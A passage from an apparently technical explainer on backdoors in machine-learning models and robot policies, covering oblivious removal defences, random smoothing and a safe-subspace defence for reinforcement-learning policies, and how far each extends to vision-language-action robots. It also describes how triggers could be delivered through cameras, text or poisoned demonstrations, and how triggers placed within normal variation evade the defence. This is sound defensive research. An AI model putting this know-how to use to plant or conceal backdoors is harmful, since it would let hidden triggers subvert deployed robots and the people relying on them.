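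The theorem gives a defender with labelled triggers a way to reconstruct the rule and recognise new triggers, but that defender already knows the backdoor exists. The theorem does not show how to tell whether an unfamiliar policy has a backdoor.

The result still separates the attackers described at the start. A demonstration supplier who can influence only the labels can't plant a cryptographically protected trigger rule, but a base-model publisher or fine-tuning service might, because it can alter the weights or the random numbers used in training. The theorem also doesn't cover a supplier who uses the secret key to design training inputs.

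### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) take a different approach that does not require detection. They compare it to washing hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

The idea comes from methods for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100 (keeping only the last two digits) but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of questions. To add 7 and 5, the user picks a random number, say 30, and asks for 7 + 30, which is 37, and 5 − 30, which is 75 modulo 100, then asks for 37 + 75 and gets 12. If each answer has an 85% chance of being right, all three are right about 61% of the time. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result almost always gives 12.

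A similar method works for a model whose correct answers lie close to a straight line. Suppose the correct answer to input x is 2x + 1, but a backdoor makes the model answer 100 when x is 3. The defender can estimate the correct answer at 3 without using the model's answer there. They ask about two random inputs, perhaps 5 and 9, get 11 and 19, and extend the line through those points back to 3, which gives 7. When the model takes many input variables, the defender chooses random points on a line through the suspicious input, repeats the process with other lines and takes the median of the estimates.

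*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* proves that such methods work in three settings:

| Correct answers are close to | What the defender gets | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A function built from simple patterns of yes-or-no inputs, each making a substantial contribution | A complete clean model | Some correctly labelled examples |
| A linear function | A clean answer to one input at a time | Errors grow with the number of inputs |
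| A polynomial | A clean answer to one input at a time | Errors grow much faster |

The first setting includes shallow decision trees. In all three settings, the defender needs only query access and makes no assumption about how the attacker built the model. The model must be accurate on average, which the defender can check with a small test. The main assumption is that the task's correct answers have the stated form and its inputs are spread evenly over their possible range.

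The basic method for linear functions guarantees an error of at most δ if the original model is usually accurate to within δ/(20n), where n is the number of values in the input. A 256-by-256-pixel colour image has 196,608 values, so the original model would have to be about four million times as precise as the answer the defender wants.

Random smoothing is a simpler method. The defender adds noise to an input several times and averages the model's answers. This can work against a trigger that depends on tiny changes, but it fails if the attacker has corrupted the answers for every input near the one they care about. For example, if the trigger is a red mug, the noisy copies of the picture still show a red mug. The oblivious methods avoid this problem by querying the model on inputs far from the suspicious one.

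### How much of this reaches a robot policy

Most of these theorems concern a model that gives one label to each input. A robot policy usually chooses from a continuous range of movements, and each movement changes what the camera sees next.

| Result | Bearing on a robot policy | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 3/n testing bound | Applies directly | Nothing, if the test matches working conditions |
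| Signature backdoor | Probably carries over | A proof for policies, and a way to deliver the signature |
| White-box undetectability | Not extended | Proofs for ordinary VLAs, whose weights are neither fixed random features nor obfuscated |
| Kaneko's theorem | Argument probably covers some poisoned demonstrations | Tests on robots, and a reliable way to tell when the backdoor has fired |
| Removal without detection | Not extended | A task with suitably simple correct answers |

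An attacker would have trouble triggering the signature backdoor through a camera, because lighting and movement change the pixel values in every frame. Goldwasser and colleagues note that error-correcting codes could make the backdoor tolerate some noise. A written instruction would be easier to use, since the text can reach the model exactly as the attacker wrote it.

Kaneko's argument fits DropVLA fairly well, because the attacker alters only demonstrations and a tester can check whether the gripper opens. The argument does not cover backdoors that an attacker writes directly into the weights, as in the TrojanMaxxing experiments.

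The oblivious methods fit robotics least well. The correct motor command is unlikely to be a simple function of an image's pixels. Images drawn uniformly at random from all possible pixel values would be static, and a policy's outputs on them would reveal nothing about how to pick up a cup.

The closest theorem to a robot policy comes from Bharti, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning*. They consider a user who downloads a policy trained by trial and error and can't afford to retrain it. Their defence has three steps:

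1. The user runs the policy in a place known to be free of triggers and records what it observes.
2. A standard calculation finds the main ways in which those observations vary, which together form a "safe subspace".
3. From then on, the software removes everything outside this subspace from each observation before the policy sees it.

If the trigger lies entirely outside the safe subspace, this removes it without anyone identifying it. The theorem limits how much performance the policy can lose, but it also requires a smooth policy and a fixed list of possible actions. OpenVLA's action tokens fit the last condition better than SmolVLA's continuous movements. The number of clean observations the proof requires grows with the fourth power of the task's time horizon, so extending the horizon from 10 steps to 100 multiplies that number by 10,000.

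Bharti and colleagues tested the defence on two Atari games, where it worked well. In Breakout, where the player knocks tiles out of a wall, their trigger was a white square in a corner of the screen that is normally empty. Vyas and colleagues used a missing tile as the trigger instead. Missing tiles are a normal part of the game, so the trigger lay inside the safe subspace and the defence failed to remove it. A red mug used as a trigger could survive the defence for the same reason in a warehouse where the clean recordings already include other mugs and red objects.
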